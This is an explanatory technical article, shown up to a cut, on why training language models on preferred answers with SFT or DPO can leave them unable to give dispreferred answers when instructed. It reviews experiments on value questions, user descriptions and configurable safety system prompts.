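# Why training on preferred answers can leave a language model unable to give the dispreferred answer when asked

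## Preference pairs, conditions and the two training losses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then use a second stage, called post-training, to make the answers people want more likely than the answers they don't want. Much of post-training uses comparisons, in which someone marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better. Training on these comparisons is an effective way to set how a model answers by default, but the model may then keep giving the preferred kind of answer even when an instruction explicitly asks for the other kind. Researchers have measured this effect in several settings, and their findings suggest more than one possible cause.

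In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of CDEval's value scales and then asked them for the other side. CDEval is a benchmark of 2,953 two-choice questions about everyday decisions, and one of its scales runs from group loyalty to individual autonomy. A user might ask a similar question: "My colleagues have lunch together every Friday. I would rather spend that hour at the swimming pool. What should I do?" One reasonable answer is to go swimming, because the lunch hour is the user's own. Another is to join the colleagues, because shared habits hold a group together. A line of text before the question can specify which kind of answer the user wants, such as "put individual autonomy and personal choice first" or "put loyalty to the group first".

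### Pairs and conditions

Suppose the people who compared the two answers preferred the swimming answer. The prompt x, the preferred answer y+ (go swimming) and the dispreferred answer y- (join the table) then form a preference pair. The label determines which answer training will favour, but y- may still be a good answer for someone. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar et al., 2025) describes a question about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most users prefer the short, direct answer, but a practical user may have good reason to prefer the other, which also covers packaging.

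A condition, s, is text in the prompt that says which kind of answer the user wants. The preferred condition s+ calls for y+ (here, the line about individual autonomy), and the dispreferred condition s- calls for y- (the line about the group). The form of the conditions varies between experiments. Balepur and colleagues use one-sentence descriptions of a user, such as a person who is direct and likes concise sources. *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) uses two opposite system prompts, one describing a harmless assistant and the other an uncensored one. A system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation.

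Default behaviour is what the model does with no condition. Steerability is how reliably it gives the kind of answer that a condition specifies. A model can strongly favour one kind of answer by default and still be fully steerable, which is often what developers intend. Dierking and colleagues mention an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan.

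We can express both notions with one number, the log-odds z(s), which is the logarithm of the ratio of y+'s probability to y-'s under condition s. When z is positive, the swimming answer is more likely than the lunch answer. If the group-loyalty line makes the lunch answer nine times as likely as the swimming answer, z(s-) is -log 9, or about -2.2. A steerable model has a positive z under s+ and a negative z under s-.

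Researchers measure steerability on different scales. Dierking and colleagues count a question as steerable only if the model picks the right answer under both instructions, so a model that ignores instructions scores zero rather than half. Gallego reports the share of compliant answers separately for each condition, so the same model could score 1 under one prompt and 0 under the other. Balepur and colleagues mostly have a judge model compare the answers of two trained models, which gives a win rate but not an absolute score for either model.

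After training, the model fails to give the opposite of the swimming answer when asked, although that answer and others like it have become very familiar to it. The instruction to put the group first is in its input, in ordinary words, and the untrained model often followed instructions of this sort. The failure is puzzling partly because we compare the model to a human employee, who could use knowledge of which answer the boss likes to produce the opposite on request. Training changes the probabilities of answers given inputs. It doesn't give the model the statement "people prefer the swimming answer" to store and reverse when needed. How the probabilities change depends on the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small.

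### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model an input and a target answer and raises the probability of that target. With y+ as the target, the loss is

`L_SFT = −log π(y+ | x, s)`

Here π(y+ | x, s) is the probability that the model gives the answer y+ when its input is the prompt x and the condition s. If training uses no condition, s is omitted. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. The loss is 0.69 for a target with probability 0.5, 0.11 for one with probability 0.9, and 0 for one with probability 1. A model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is therefore a sum over tokens, and training pushes up the probability of each one.

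The loss reaches zero only when the model gives y+ every time. The dispreferred answer does not appear in the formula. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists SFT on preferred answers among the methods without a "negative gradient", meaning a term that pushes down the probability of a particular answer.

### Direct preference optimization

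Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers in the pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, developers use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

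The shortcut rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward, one can write down the model that strikes the best balance between reward and drift. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward of an answer in terms of the model: it is β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options, makes the chance that a person prefers one answer a function of the difference between the two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and with it the need for a separate reward model. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

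`L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log π(y+ | x, s)/π_ref(y+ | x, s) − log π(y- | x, s)/π_ref(y- | x, s) ] )`

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely y+ has become since then, and the second does the same for y-. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) equal to one half. The positive number β sets how much a given change affects the loss.

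In terms of the log-odds, the formula shrinks to

`L_DPO = −log σ( β [ z(s) − z_ref(s) ] )`

This shorter version makes it easier to see what the loss responds to. At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69, whichever answer the model favoured to begin with. From there the loss falls only as z rises above its own starting value. To bring it down to 0.11 with β at 1, training has to multiply the odds of swimming against lunch by nine. With β at 0.1, the value that Balepur and colleagues used, it has to multiply them by nine to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion. A small β therefore keeps the pressure on for much longer. (Dierking and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of this number, so that in their results a large β means strong pressure. A DPO coefficient of 0.05 appears there as 20.)

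The two losses have different ideal end points. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) illustrates this with a toy case of three possible answers. A model that gives the preferred answer 20% of the time, the dispreferred answer never, and a third answer 80% of the time has a DPO loss of zero, but SFT would still penalise it heavily. In the lunch example, the third answer might be to ask the colleagues to move their lunch to Thursday. DPO does not penalise that answer as long as the probability of swimming has risen enough relative to that of joining the table, whereas SFT on y+ penalises any probability given to answers other than swimming. The effect of each loss on the probability of y- during real training is more complicated, and one of the rival explanations depends on it.

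The two losses are also less distinct in published experiments than in their formulas. Dierking and colleagues used the ordinary SFT loss for GPT-4.1 mini. For the open models Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, they first rescaled the probabilities of the two listed answers to sum to one, then applied the SFT loss. The resulting loss equals −log σ(z), which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns both answers the same probability. The "SFT" experiments on these two models therefore used a loss that contrasts the two answers, so their results do not show what happens when y- is absent from training.

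### Five designs that are easy to confuse

A training design consists of a loss, the conditions that appear in the training data, and the answer favoured under each condition. Training is one-sided if y+ is always the favoured answer, whether the data contain no condition or only conditions that ask for y+. It is two-sided if y+ is favoured under s+ and y- under s-.

Two-sided DPO needs no new comparisons. Gallego reasons that if one answer is preferred under one system prompt, the other must be preferred under the opposite prompt. He therefore uses every pair twice, the second time as a reversed pair, under s- and with the labels swapped. In the lunch example, the reversed pair would include the line about group loyalty and label joining the table as the better answer.

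| Design | No condition, or s+ | Under s- | Does the loss contain the other answer? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) SFT on y+ with no condition | y+ is the target | no training | no | Dierking and colleagues (GPT-4.1 mini) |
| (b) SFT on y+ under s+ only | y+ is the target | no training | no | Balepur and colleagues |
| (c) DPO with no condition or under s+ only | y+ beats y- | no training | yes | Dierking and colleagues; Balepur and colleagues; Gallego (baseline) |
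| (d) SFT on y+ under s+ and on y- under s- | y+ is the target | y- is the target | no | Balepur and colleagues (appendix) |
| (e) DPO with reversed pairs | y+ beats y- | y- beats y+ | yes | Gallego; Balepur and colleagues (appendix) |

Design (d) causes the most confusion. Each training example contains only the answer favoured under its condition, so "SFT on the preferred side" accurately describes (d) as well as (a) and (b). But design (d) trains the model on the lunch answer as often as the swimming answer, while (a) and (b) never train it to give the lunch answer under any instruction. A claim that SFT on preferred answers does or does not produce a steerable model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three designs it refers to. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a paper on language models as counsellors, includes a baseline called "SFT on positives", which is design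 (a) because it trains on the chosen answers alone and adds no instruction.

The table also shows which comparisons isolate a single change. Gallego compares (c) with (e), which keeps the loss fixed and adds the second condition. Comparing (d) with (e) keeps the conditions fixed and adds the contrast between answers. Comparing (a) with (e) changes both, so an experimenter cannot tell which one mattered.

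Real data do not fit this scheme exactly. In Balepur and colleagues' data, the user description changes from one question to the next, so a model in design (b) may see one user who wants detail and another who wants brevity. Each pair is one-sided, but the model gets some practice in adjusting to descriptions across the dataset. Balepur and colleagues also apply DPO to a model that has already gone through SFT, whereas Dierking and colleagues apply it directly to the base model.

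### Three outcomes under the dispreferred condition

If the trained model receives the line about group loyalty and still recommends the swimming pool, this could have come about in three quite different ways.

The model may never have acquired the behaviour. Perhaps it could not apply such an instruction to such a question before training, and training did not teach it to. It may instead have had the behaviour and lost it because training overwrote whatever produced the lunch answer. Gallego describes his one-sided DPO model this way, saying that it "has forgotten" how to be uncensored when prompted to be. The third possibility is that the model still has the behaviour but does not show it in response to this prompt, though a different prompt or a light intervention would bring it out.

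The remedy depends on why the model fails to give the dispreferred answer when asked. If it never learned the behaviour, it needs examples. If training destroyed the behaviour, the remedy is gentler training or repair afterwards. If the model still has the behaviour but doesn't use it, a better prompt may be enough.

Testing the model both before and after training separates the first case from the other two. A drop in Gallego's score shows that the model used to comply more often, but the score would fall equally whether the model had lost the ability or still had it and didn't use it. To tell these apart, Dierking and colleagues test recognition. The model reads the question, two answers and a description of one value, and has to pick the answer that fits the description better, without giving that answer as its own. They also tell the model in the prompt that its own preference doesn't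 matter. If the model fails at both recognition and steering, they call the failure a "can't"; if it recognises the matching answer but doesn't give it when told to, they call it a "won't".

A multiple-choice test is an imperfect measure of whether a model can give an answer itself. A model might pick out the lunch answer from a list of two but be unable to write one unaided. A model that fails the test may still argue for lunch with the colleagues when it answers in its own words.

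## What the experiments found under each condition

How much steerability a model loses in one-sided training depends heavily on how researchers test it. Dierking and colleagues trained models on value questions, then tested them on both picking an answer from a list and writing one. Gallego trained models to give harmless answers to harmful requests and checked what they wrote when told to be uncensored. Balepur and colleagues trained models on ordinary preference data, with and without descriptions of users, and had a judge model compare the results. Only Dierking and colleagues measured steerability before and after plain SFT.

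### Value questions with two options

CDEval's six scales come from Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing national cultures. They cover group against individual, acceptance of hierarchy, tolerance of uncertainty, achievement against care for others, long-term against short-term thinking, and indulgence against restraint. Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each scale, for twelve runs per model. Averaging the two runs on a scale cancels out the model's original leaning. If the model favours the group on 60% of questions before training, it starts with 60% of its answers matching the target in one run and 40% in the other, which averages to 50%.

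The training prompts contained no condition. Each had a question, two possible actions, and an instruction to answer "according to the perspective you would normally take". The favoured action always came from the same end of the scale. For GPT-4.1 mini, SFT on these prompts is design (a), and DPO is design (c) without a condition. The "SFT" runs on Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 are closer to (c), because their loss contrasts the two options.

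The steering test keeps the question and the two actions and adds a principle, such as giving priority to loyalty and cohesion within the group. The instruction tells the model that it "MUST follow the decision principle without exception" and that any other answer is wrong, so the model can't reasonably treat the principle as one consideration among several, as it might with a mild hint.

Dierking and colleagues show the options in both orders and average the probabilities, so a model can't score by always picking the first option. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows both instructions.

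When steering failed, the models chose the trained side under both instructions. Under this rule, a score near zero therefore means that they almost always failed under the dispreferred condition and showed no visible failure under the preferred one. But success under the preferred condition is little evidence that a model follows the instruction, because a model that ignores it also recommends swimming.

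For Llama-3.1, the share of steerable questions fell from 88% before training to 27% after 48 training steps, each on a single question, and to 0.9% by the end of training. With no instruction, the trained model picked the trained side on essentially every question. Its score on the recognition test also fell.

All of these figures come from questions the model had not seen in training. Dierking and colleagues trained on 1,417 questions and tested on 1,536, and they kept two topics, work and family, out of training. Llama did no better on those topics, with steerability at about 1% on each. The model had therefore learned something broader than a list of answers, since learning to favour the individual from questions about education and leisure also led it to fail to put the group first in questions about family life.

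Steerability fell in all twelve Llama runs. The untrained model had a clear leaning on five of the six scales, and on those five, steerability fell faster in the run that trained against the leaning. In that run, following the opposed instruction means choosing the side that the untrained model tended to choose without any instruction, so the failure can't be explained by the model never having had the behaviour.

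Training taught the models to write out the chosen action, but the test measured the probabilities of the letters A and B. In three of the twelve Llama runs, the final model put almost no probability on either letter, so the test compared two tiny numbers. This can't explain the whole result, because steerability was at most 0.9% in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability. Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration only once, though luck is an unlikely explanation because all twelve runs had the same outcome. They also had no control run in which SFT trained for just as long on the same questions without favouring a side. Such a run would show how much of the loss comes from narrow training itself.

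The exact figures are also weaker evidence about plain SFT than they seem. Dierking and colleagues plot the decline for all three models but give start and end values only for Llama, which was trained with a loss that contrasts the two answers. GPT-4.1 mini was trained with a loss that lacks this contrast, and its curve shows the same kind of decline.

Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment on opinion questions from the Pew American Trends Panel, a long-running survey of US adults. The two sides were the majority positions of opposing groups, either very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans or atheists and Protestants. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% on the political questions and from 42% to 32% on the religious ones. The religious test set had only 50 questions, so the ten-point drop is a difference of about five questions.

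These drops are much smaller than on CDEval, partly because the untrained model could follow both instructions on fewer than half of the questions. Dierking and colleagues add that the training signal is harder to learn and to generalise here. That seems plausible, because GPT-4 wrote the CDEval questions so that each action clearly expresses one side, whereas a group's position on one policy doesn't always predict its position on another. The near-total loss on CDEval may therefore be close to a worst case.

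### How hard the training pushes

In the DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, Dierking and colleagues used four values of the DPO coefficient, from 2 (weak pressure) to 0.05 (strong pressure). With a coefficient of 2, training only has to triple the odds of the swimming answer over the lunch answer to reduce the loss to 0.11. With 0.05, it would have to multiply those odds by 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion, so in practice the pressure continues throughout training.

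Steerability fell below 25% at the strongest setting and stayed above 80% at the weakest, but the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. The weakest setting therefore produced what many developers want, a model with a firm default that still does what the user asks, even though it was trained on purely one-sided data. Anyone who argues that one-sided data always destroy steerability would have to explain this run.

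The GPT-4.1 mini results don't establish whether SFT or DPO reduces steerability more, even though both methods were tested on the same questions. The model kept most of its steerability at one DPO setting and lost most of it at another, and there is no agreed way to say which setting matches three passes of SFT. Dierking and colleagues also warn against measuring the training pressure of different methods on one scale.

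Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In multiple choice, steerability fell over training at every level of reward pressure, and faster at the higher levels. Training moved the default even when the preference labels were not unanimous. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the reward model still scored the majority answer higher on nearly all questions. At the highest reward pressure, the default ended up on the trained side 92% of the time with unanimous labels, 93% with a quarter flipped, and 70% with 45% flipped.

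### The same models in their own words

For the free-form test, Dierking and colleagues removed the two actions and asked the model to explain its view in a few sentences. A judge model then placed each answer on a seven-point scale. When the model has an instruction to follow, 7 means that it takes the requested side completely, 4 that it stays neutral, and anything below 4 that it argues for the other side. Llama's results on the two tests came apart as training went on:

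| Training steps | Multiple choice: follows both instructions | Free-form, no instruction (7 = trained side) | Free-form, told to take the opposed side (7 = full compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 1,314 steps, Llama almost always picked the trained action from the list, whichever side it was told to choose. When it wrote its own answer to the same questions, it still leaned toward the requested side on average. When it was asked for the trained side, compliance did not fall, moving from 6.53 after 48 steps to 6.59 at the end.

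The opposed instruction moved Llama's average answer further after training than before, measured from its average answer without an instruction. Before training, the average without an instruction was 4.00, and the instruction moved it 2.28 points toward the opposed side. After training, the average without an instruction was 6.09, on the trained side, and the instruction moved it 3.21 points to 2.88 (equivalent to a compliance score of 5.12). Because the trained model started further from the opposed end of the scale, the instruction covered only about 63% of the distance to that end, compared with 76% before training. On this measure, Llama still responded to the instruction, but not enough to fully offset the shift in its starting point.

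This calculation uses averages, which don't show how compliance varied across questions. A mean of 5.12 could come from mild compliance on every question, or from full compliance on most questions and answers that clearly went against the instruction on the rest. The judge also scored only one answer for each pairing of question and instruction.

The evidence on plain SFT is even more limited. Dierking and colleagues took a fixed sample of 75 answers that GPT-4.1 mini gave under the opposed instruction at each checkpoint, and had a language model review them without telling it which checkpoint they came from. Compliance stayed high through most of training but declined at the last two checkpoints, which followed the second and third passes through the data.

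In the reinforcement learning runs, the steerability of free-form answers fell with the length of training but not with reward pressure. One of the weakest settings ended with an average of 4.31 over both instructions, close to the score of a model that ignores them, while the strongest ended at 5.38. At that weak setting, the model's default had not moved to the trained side, so a growing preference for that side can't explain the loss. The judge also rejected about a third of the answers at both settings as malformed. Some of the decline in steerability looks like general damage from long training on a narrow task.

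This comparison also confounds answer format with training. The models were trained only on multiple choice, so the free-form test measures how far the effect carries over to an untrained format. Free-form answers may be more robust in general, or they may have held up here only because they weren't trained. Training and testing on free-form answers would help separate these possibilities.

### Harmful requests under two system prompts

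Gallego had reported an experiment of this kind two years earlier, on two open models, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral (7 billion parameters) and SOLAR-Instruct (10.7 billion). The prompts asked for harmful help. To make each preference pair, Gallego had a language model criticise an uncensored answer and rewrite it into a harmless one. The rewrite was y+ and the original was y-.

Gallego trained the one-sided baseline with DPO under the harmless system prompt only (design (c) with s+), then tested it under either that prompt or the uncensored one. GPT-4 classified each answer as safe or uncensored, and the score is the share of answers that matched the system prompt. On held-out answers, GPT-4's classifications had an F1 score of 99.2%.

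Gallego ran the comparison twice. The second time, the training data also included examples in which the model had to answer either as an honest assistant or as an assigned character.

| Model and training data | Harmless prompt: before → after DPO | Uncensored prompt: before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, safety data only | 0.73 → 0.96 | 0.85 → 0.12 |
| SOLAR, safety data only | 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.65 → 0.00 |
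| OpenHermes, with added data | 0.73 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.12 |
| SOLAR, with added data | 0.77 → 1.00 | 0.38 → 0.00 |

In both runs, the trained model followed the prompt used in training somewhat more often and the uncensored prompt far less often. OpenHermes went from following the uncensored prompt most of the time to following it about one time in eight, and SOLAR stopped following it altogether. This loss did not occur when Gallego added reversed pairs.

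The scores from before training can't depend on the training data, so they should be the same in both runs if the test was the same. Three of the four changed. SOLAR's score under the uncensored prompt was 0.65 in one run and 0.38 in the other, and Gallego doesn't explain the difference. It is therefore uncertain how far SOLAR's score fell, although it ended at zero in both runs. The OpenHermes result is clearer, because in both runs the model clearly had the behaviour before training.

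The models still responded to some system prompts. After DPO on the combined data, both scored 0.94 at playing an assigned character, up from 0.82 for OpenHermes and 0.59 for SOLAR. The added data contained prompts of this kind, so the models may have kept the abilities that the training still covered.

Gallego's models wrote their answers freely, yet they lost far more of their ability to give the dispreferred answer than Llama did in the free-form test on value questions. This may be because they were also trained on written answers. The scoring may also contribute, since a yes-or-no verdict counts a half-hearted answer as a complete failure, while a seven-point scale would record a small decline. Many chat models have also already learned to refuse harmful requests, so one-sided DPO may have strengthened an existing habit. Gallego gives neither the DPO coefficient nor the number of training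 steps, so we can't compare how strongly training pushed the models. Gallego also ran no SFT, so we don't know whether SFT on the harmless answers would have had the same effect.

### Descriptions of users

Balepur and colleagues tested whether including descriptions of users in training helps a model that will later receive such descriptions. They used a large model, Llama-3.1 405B, to infer two descriptions from each preference pair, one of a user who would prefer the chosen answer and one of a user who would prefer the rejected answer. They then trained two versions of the smaller Llama-3.1 8B with SFT followed by DPO, one without descriptions and one with the descriptions that matched the chosen answers.

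Both versions are one-sided, and their DPO stages fall under design (c). Neither version's training included descriptions of people who would prefer the rejected answer. Balepur and colleagues left these out because training on them brought little benefit. At test time, both versions received both kinds of description, which serve as s+ and s-.

The judge model compared the two versions' answers on how well they suited the user and on general quality. Balepur and colleagues combine these judgments into a single gain. They exclude ties, rescale each win rate so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100, and average the two results. In one comparison under s-, the version with descriptions won 71% of the decided cases on suiting the user and 64% on quality. These rates rescale to 42 and 29, which average to a gain of about 36.

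The test used three datasets: questions asking for advice (BeaverTails), conversations with an assistant (Anthropic HHH), and memory aids for vocabulary (Mnemonic). The descriptions came either from a similar training question or, for two of the datasets, from the test question's own pair of answers. The second source is less realistic because the description can reveal what those answers contained.

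| Dataset and source of description | Gain under s+ (user prefers the chosen answer) | Gain under s- (user prefers the rejected answer) |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, similar question | 21.3 | 17.9 |
| BeaverTails, same question | 12.5 | 21.3 |
| HHH, similar question | 3.3 | 35.6 |
| HHH, same question | 9.4 | 28.6 |
| Mnemonic, similar question | 20.7 | 13.3 |

Balepur and colleagues report a mean gain of 23.7 under s- and 13.4 under s+, though the rows for s- average 23.3. They conclude that a model trained without descriptions sometimes adapts to users who prefer the usual answer but rarely to users who prefer the other one. The table supports this less firmly than the means suggest, because the gain is larger under s+ in two of the five comparisons and the whole difference in means comes from one dataset, HHH. Without HHH, the means are 17.5 under s- and 18.2 under s+.

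The HHH result seems to be more than an artifact of the models sometimes repeating themselves until they ran out of space. When Balepur and colleagues removed those cases, the gains under s- shrank to 14.4 and 20.2, and the gains under s+ turned negative, at −10.4 and −11.9. The version trained without descriptions was then better for users who prefer the usual answer, because its default answer already suited them.

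Length may account for part of the gap. In BeaverTails and HHH, the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, and the descriptions inferred from rejected answers often call for short, direct answers. In this comparison, the version without descriptions wrote 7.0 sentences on average and the version with them wrote 5.4. A model that writes less would please more of the users who want brevity, even if it didn't adapt to anyone. In Mnemonic, the chosen and rejected answers are equally long, and the gap is reversed. Balepur and colleagues chose not to correct for length, which is reasonable because length is often what the user asked for.

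The judge is also fairly noisy, agreeing with human raters 62% of the time on whether an answer suits the user, compared with 33% for guessing. A larger problem for our purposes is that the scores are relative, so a gain of 20 could occur whether both versions serve the user well or badly. The table also has no scores for an untrained model, so it can't show that training took anything away.

The three experiments support a loss of steerability to different degrees. The evidence is good for forced choice. Steerability toward the opposed side fell in three models and under three training methods, including on topics that training never covered, and the untrained models could be steered that way. The size of the loss still depends on the questions and on the strength of the training. For free writing, Gallego found a near-total loss on one narrow behaviour in two models, and Dierking and colleagues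 found a partial loss. Balepur and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which is more typical. The direct evidence for free writing after plain SFT is the 75 answers per checkpoint from GPT-4.1 mini.

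## First explanation: the training never asks for the other behaviour

One-sided training computes its loss only on the training prompts, and none of them calls for the dispreferred answer. The loss is therefore the same whatever the model does under s-. Dierking and colleagues make the main step of this argument when they define SFT. Under their definition, the ideal solution gives the target answer with certainty on the training prompts, and its behaviour on other prompts is unspecified. They state this as background and don't use it to explain their results.

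### Three models with the same loss

Suppose a developer uses SFT only on y+ under s+. In the lunch example, every training prompt contains the line about individual autonomy, and every target is an answer like going swimming. The loss averages −log π(y+ | x, s+) over these prompts. Two models that behave identically on them therefore have the same loss, even if only one follows the line about group loyalty when a prompt contains it.

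All three models in the table reach a loss of zero. The last column shows their loss on an extra example that pairs the group line with the lunch answer, as two-sided SFT would.

| Model | With the autonomy line | With the group line | One-sided SFT loss | Loss on the extra example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both lines | go swimming | join the colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Always recommends swimming | go swimming | go swimming | 0 | infinite |
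| Follows only the autonomy line | go swimming | a recipe for lentil soup | 0 | infinite |

The loss is infinite for two of the models because they give the lunch answer a probability of zero. A real network never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so its loss would be large but finite.

One-sided DPO also leaves z(s-) unconstrained, because its loss doesn't contain z(s-). The loss depends on how far z(s+) has risen above its starting value. In all three models z(s+) is infinite, so the loss is zero even though the models differ in z(s-). The lunch answer appears in the DPO loss, but only as the answer to avoid when the user has asked for autonomy.

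The frozen reference model doesn't solve this problem, because it ties the trained model to its starting behaviour only on the training prompts. In the objective that Dierking and colleagues give for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which DPO shares, the penalty for diverging from the starting model is an average over those prompts. A model could therefore change all its answers to the group line without incurring any penalty.

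Reversed pairs remove this freedom. Gallego (2025) applied them to writing style in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*. One system prompt specified fragmented, illogical text and another specified conventional prose. Both prompts were paired with the same two texts, and the text preferred under one prompt was dispreferred under the other. After training, all five models produced the requested level of a style more often. Mistral-Nemo's rate, for instance, rose from 60% to 83%. Gallego didn't train a model on only one side in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on both.

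### What a pretrained model already knows

One objection to this explanation is that a model may be able to respond correctly to the group line without any fine-tuning on it, because its pretraining text contains many requests followed by fitting answers.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) supports this objection. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models on about a thousand good answers with the instructions removed, so the data contained almost no information about which answer belongs to which instruction. When a judge compared these models with models tuned on the same answers plus their instructions, they still won about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned models won less than 5%. The researchers also tuned models on a single task, such as writing poems from titles. The poetry models still wrote recipes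 and biographies on request, even though a model that answered everything with a poem would have had the same training loss.

So an unconstrained behaviour can survive fine-tuning, but the same experiments suggest that it is least likely to survive when the new prompt resembles the training prompts. A model tuned on maths word problems used the style and notation of its training answers when a request looked like a maths problem, and answered most other requests normally. The steering prompts in the value experiments closely resemble the training prompts, apart from the added principle. Hewitt and colleagues also found that after tuning on one task, chess, the models answered almost everything with a chess game.

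*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel, although it uses puzzles instead of value questions. It re-examines a finding in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) that models trained with SFT memorize a task's rules and fail when the rules change. One of the puzzles was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right, but the test prompts renamed them, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

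Early in training the models mostly used the new names when the prompt asked for them, but they soon did so much less often. The Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. Lin and colleagues then kept the new names in the prompt but changed the scoring so that only the old names counted, and the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it answered as if the instruction about names weren't there. This matches the model in the table that always recommends swimming, not the one that answers with a soup recipe.

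The argument from the loss can explain why a model doesn't acquire a behaviour it lacked, but it can't by itself explain results like this one, where a model loses a behaviour it had. Training doesn't protect the ability to follow s-, but a lack of protection doesn't cause damage by itself. No one-sided training example contains s-, so if a model's behaviour under each prompt were independent of its behaviour under the others, training would leave its answers to the group line unchanged, and Llama-3.1 would have kept its 88% steerability on the value questions. The argument also doesn't explain why failing models choose the trained side instead of something arbitrary. Both facts require training under one prompt to change behaviour under another, which is the subject of the next explanation.

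### Why a varying condition becomes informative

Using a condition, such as a description of the user, lowers a model's loss only when the condition helps predict the answer. Imagine a training set in which half the target answers are short and half are long, and the questions give no clue as to which. A model that ignores the description can do no better than assign each length a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 per example. If the description specifies the length the user wants, a model that uses it can reduce this loss to zero. If every prompt contains the same description, using it doesn't reduce the loss.

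More generally, using the condition can reduce a model's average loss by at most the conditional mutual information I(y; s | x), which measures how much the condition reveals about the target answer once the question is known. It is zero if the condition never changes or if the question alone determines the answer, as it effectively does once a model has memorised its training set. Varying the condition therefore helps only if it provides information about the answer that the model can't get from the question.

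Lin and colleagues tested this by changing the data but not the loss. For every Sokoban example, they drew four random words to name the moves, and the prompt explained what each word meant. They made a similar change to an arithmetic card game, where the fixed version always counted jacks, queens and kings as 10 and the varied version used several values.

| Test with an unfamiliar instruction | Model | Fixed instruction in training | Varied instructions in training |
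|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, moves named by numbers | Qwen | 0% | 89% |
| Sokoban, moves named by numbers | Llama | 0% | 91% |
| Card game, face cards count as 5 | Qwen | 23% | 71% |
| Card game, face cards count as 5 | Llama | 0% | 64% |

Qwen's success with the original Sokoban names fell only slightly, from 98% to 91%, and both models improved on the original card game. Older work supports the same conclusion. *Only-IF* (2024) held the number of training examples at 50,000 and varied only how many different rules they covered. Models trained on more rules did better on rules they had never seen.

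In these experiments, however, the correct output changed with the instruction, so the varied Sokoban data are closer to two-sided SFT with very many conditions than to one-sided training. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) suggests why this matters. It shows that, in a simplified setting, SFT generalises to new prompts if each answer those prompts require had a probability of at least 1/log K in training, where K is the number of possible answers. One-sided SFT gives y- a training probability of zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply, though this doesn't prove that SFT must fail.

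### Varied descriptions of users

Balepur and colleagues provide the best evidence that variety helps even without training on dispreferred answers. Their training included only descriptions that matched the chosen answers, but it also helped the model serve users who would prefer the rejected ones.

A plausible reason is that, as described above, a smaller model could predict the chosen answer better by using the description than by relying on the question alone. A large model had written each description after reading both answers, so the description revealed a good deal about the chosen one. Balepur and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on evaluation data, which favours a model that has learned to use descriptions over one that has memorised its training answers. Describing a different kind of user then gives such a model a new value for an input it already uses.

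It may not have been very new, though. On the advice questions, Balepur and colleagues looked at which words distinguished the two kinds of description. About nine in ten uses of "concise" came from descriptions of users who preferred the rejected answer, and the rest from descriptions of users who preferred the chosen answer. The training set therefore probably contained some people who wanted brevity, paired with brief answers. In the lunch example, this would be like training on many users who want to go swimming and a few, with other questions, who want company. The set would then include both preferences, even though each pair favours only one. The result supports varying the conditions as a way to make a model use them, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to follow the group line from examples that all favour the individual.

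The benefit also extended to descriptions written by people. Eight students wrote 144 descriptions of their own needs and rated the answers. On the advice questions, they found the version trained with descriptions clearly better adapted to them and about equally good at answering the question. On the assistant conversations, the improvement was minor.

The variety also has to cover the behaviour in question. In the second run of the earlier safety experiment, Gallego added system prompts about honesty and role-play but not harmful requests, and obedience to the uncensored prompt still collapsed.

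### Evidence from broader post-training

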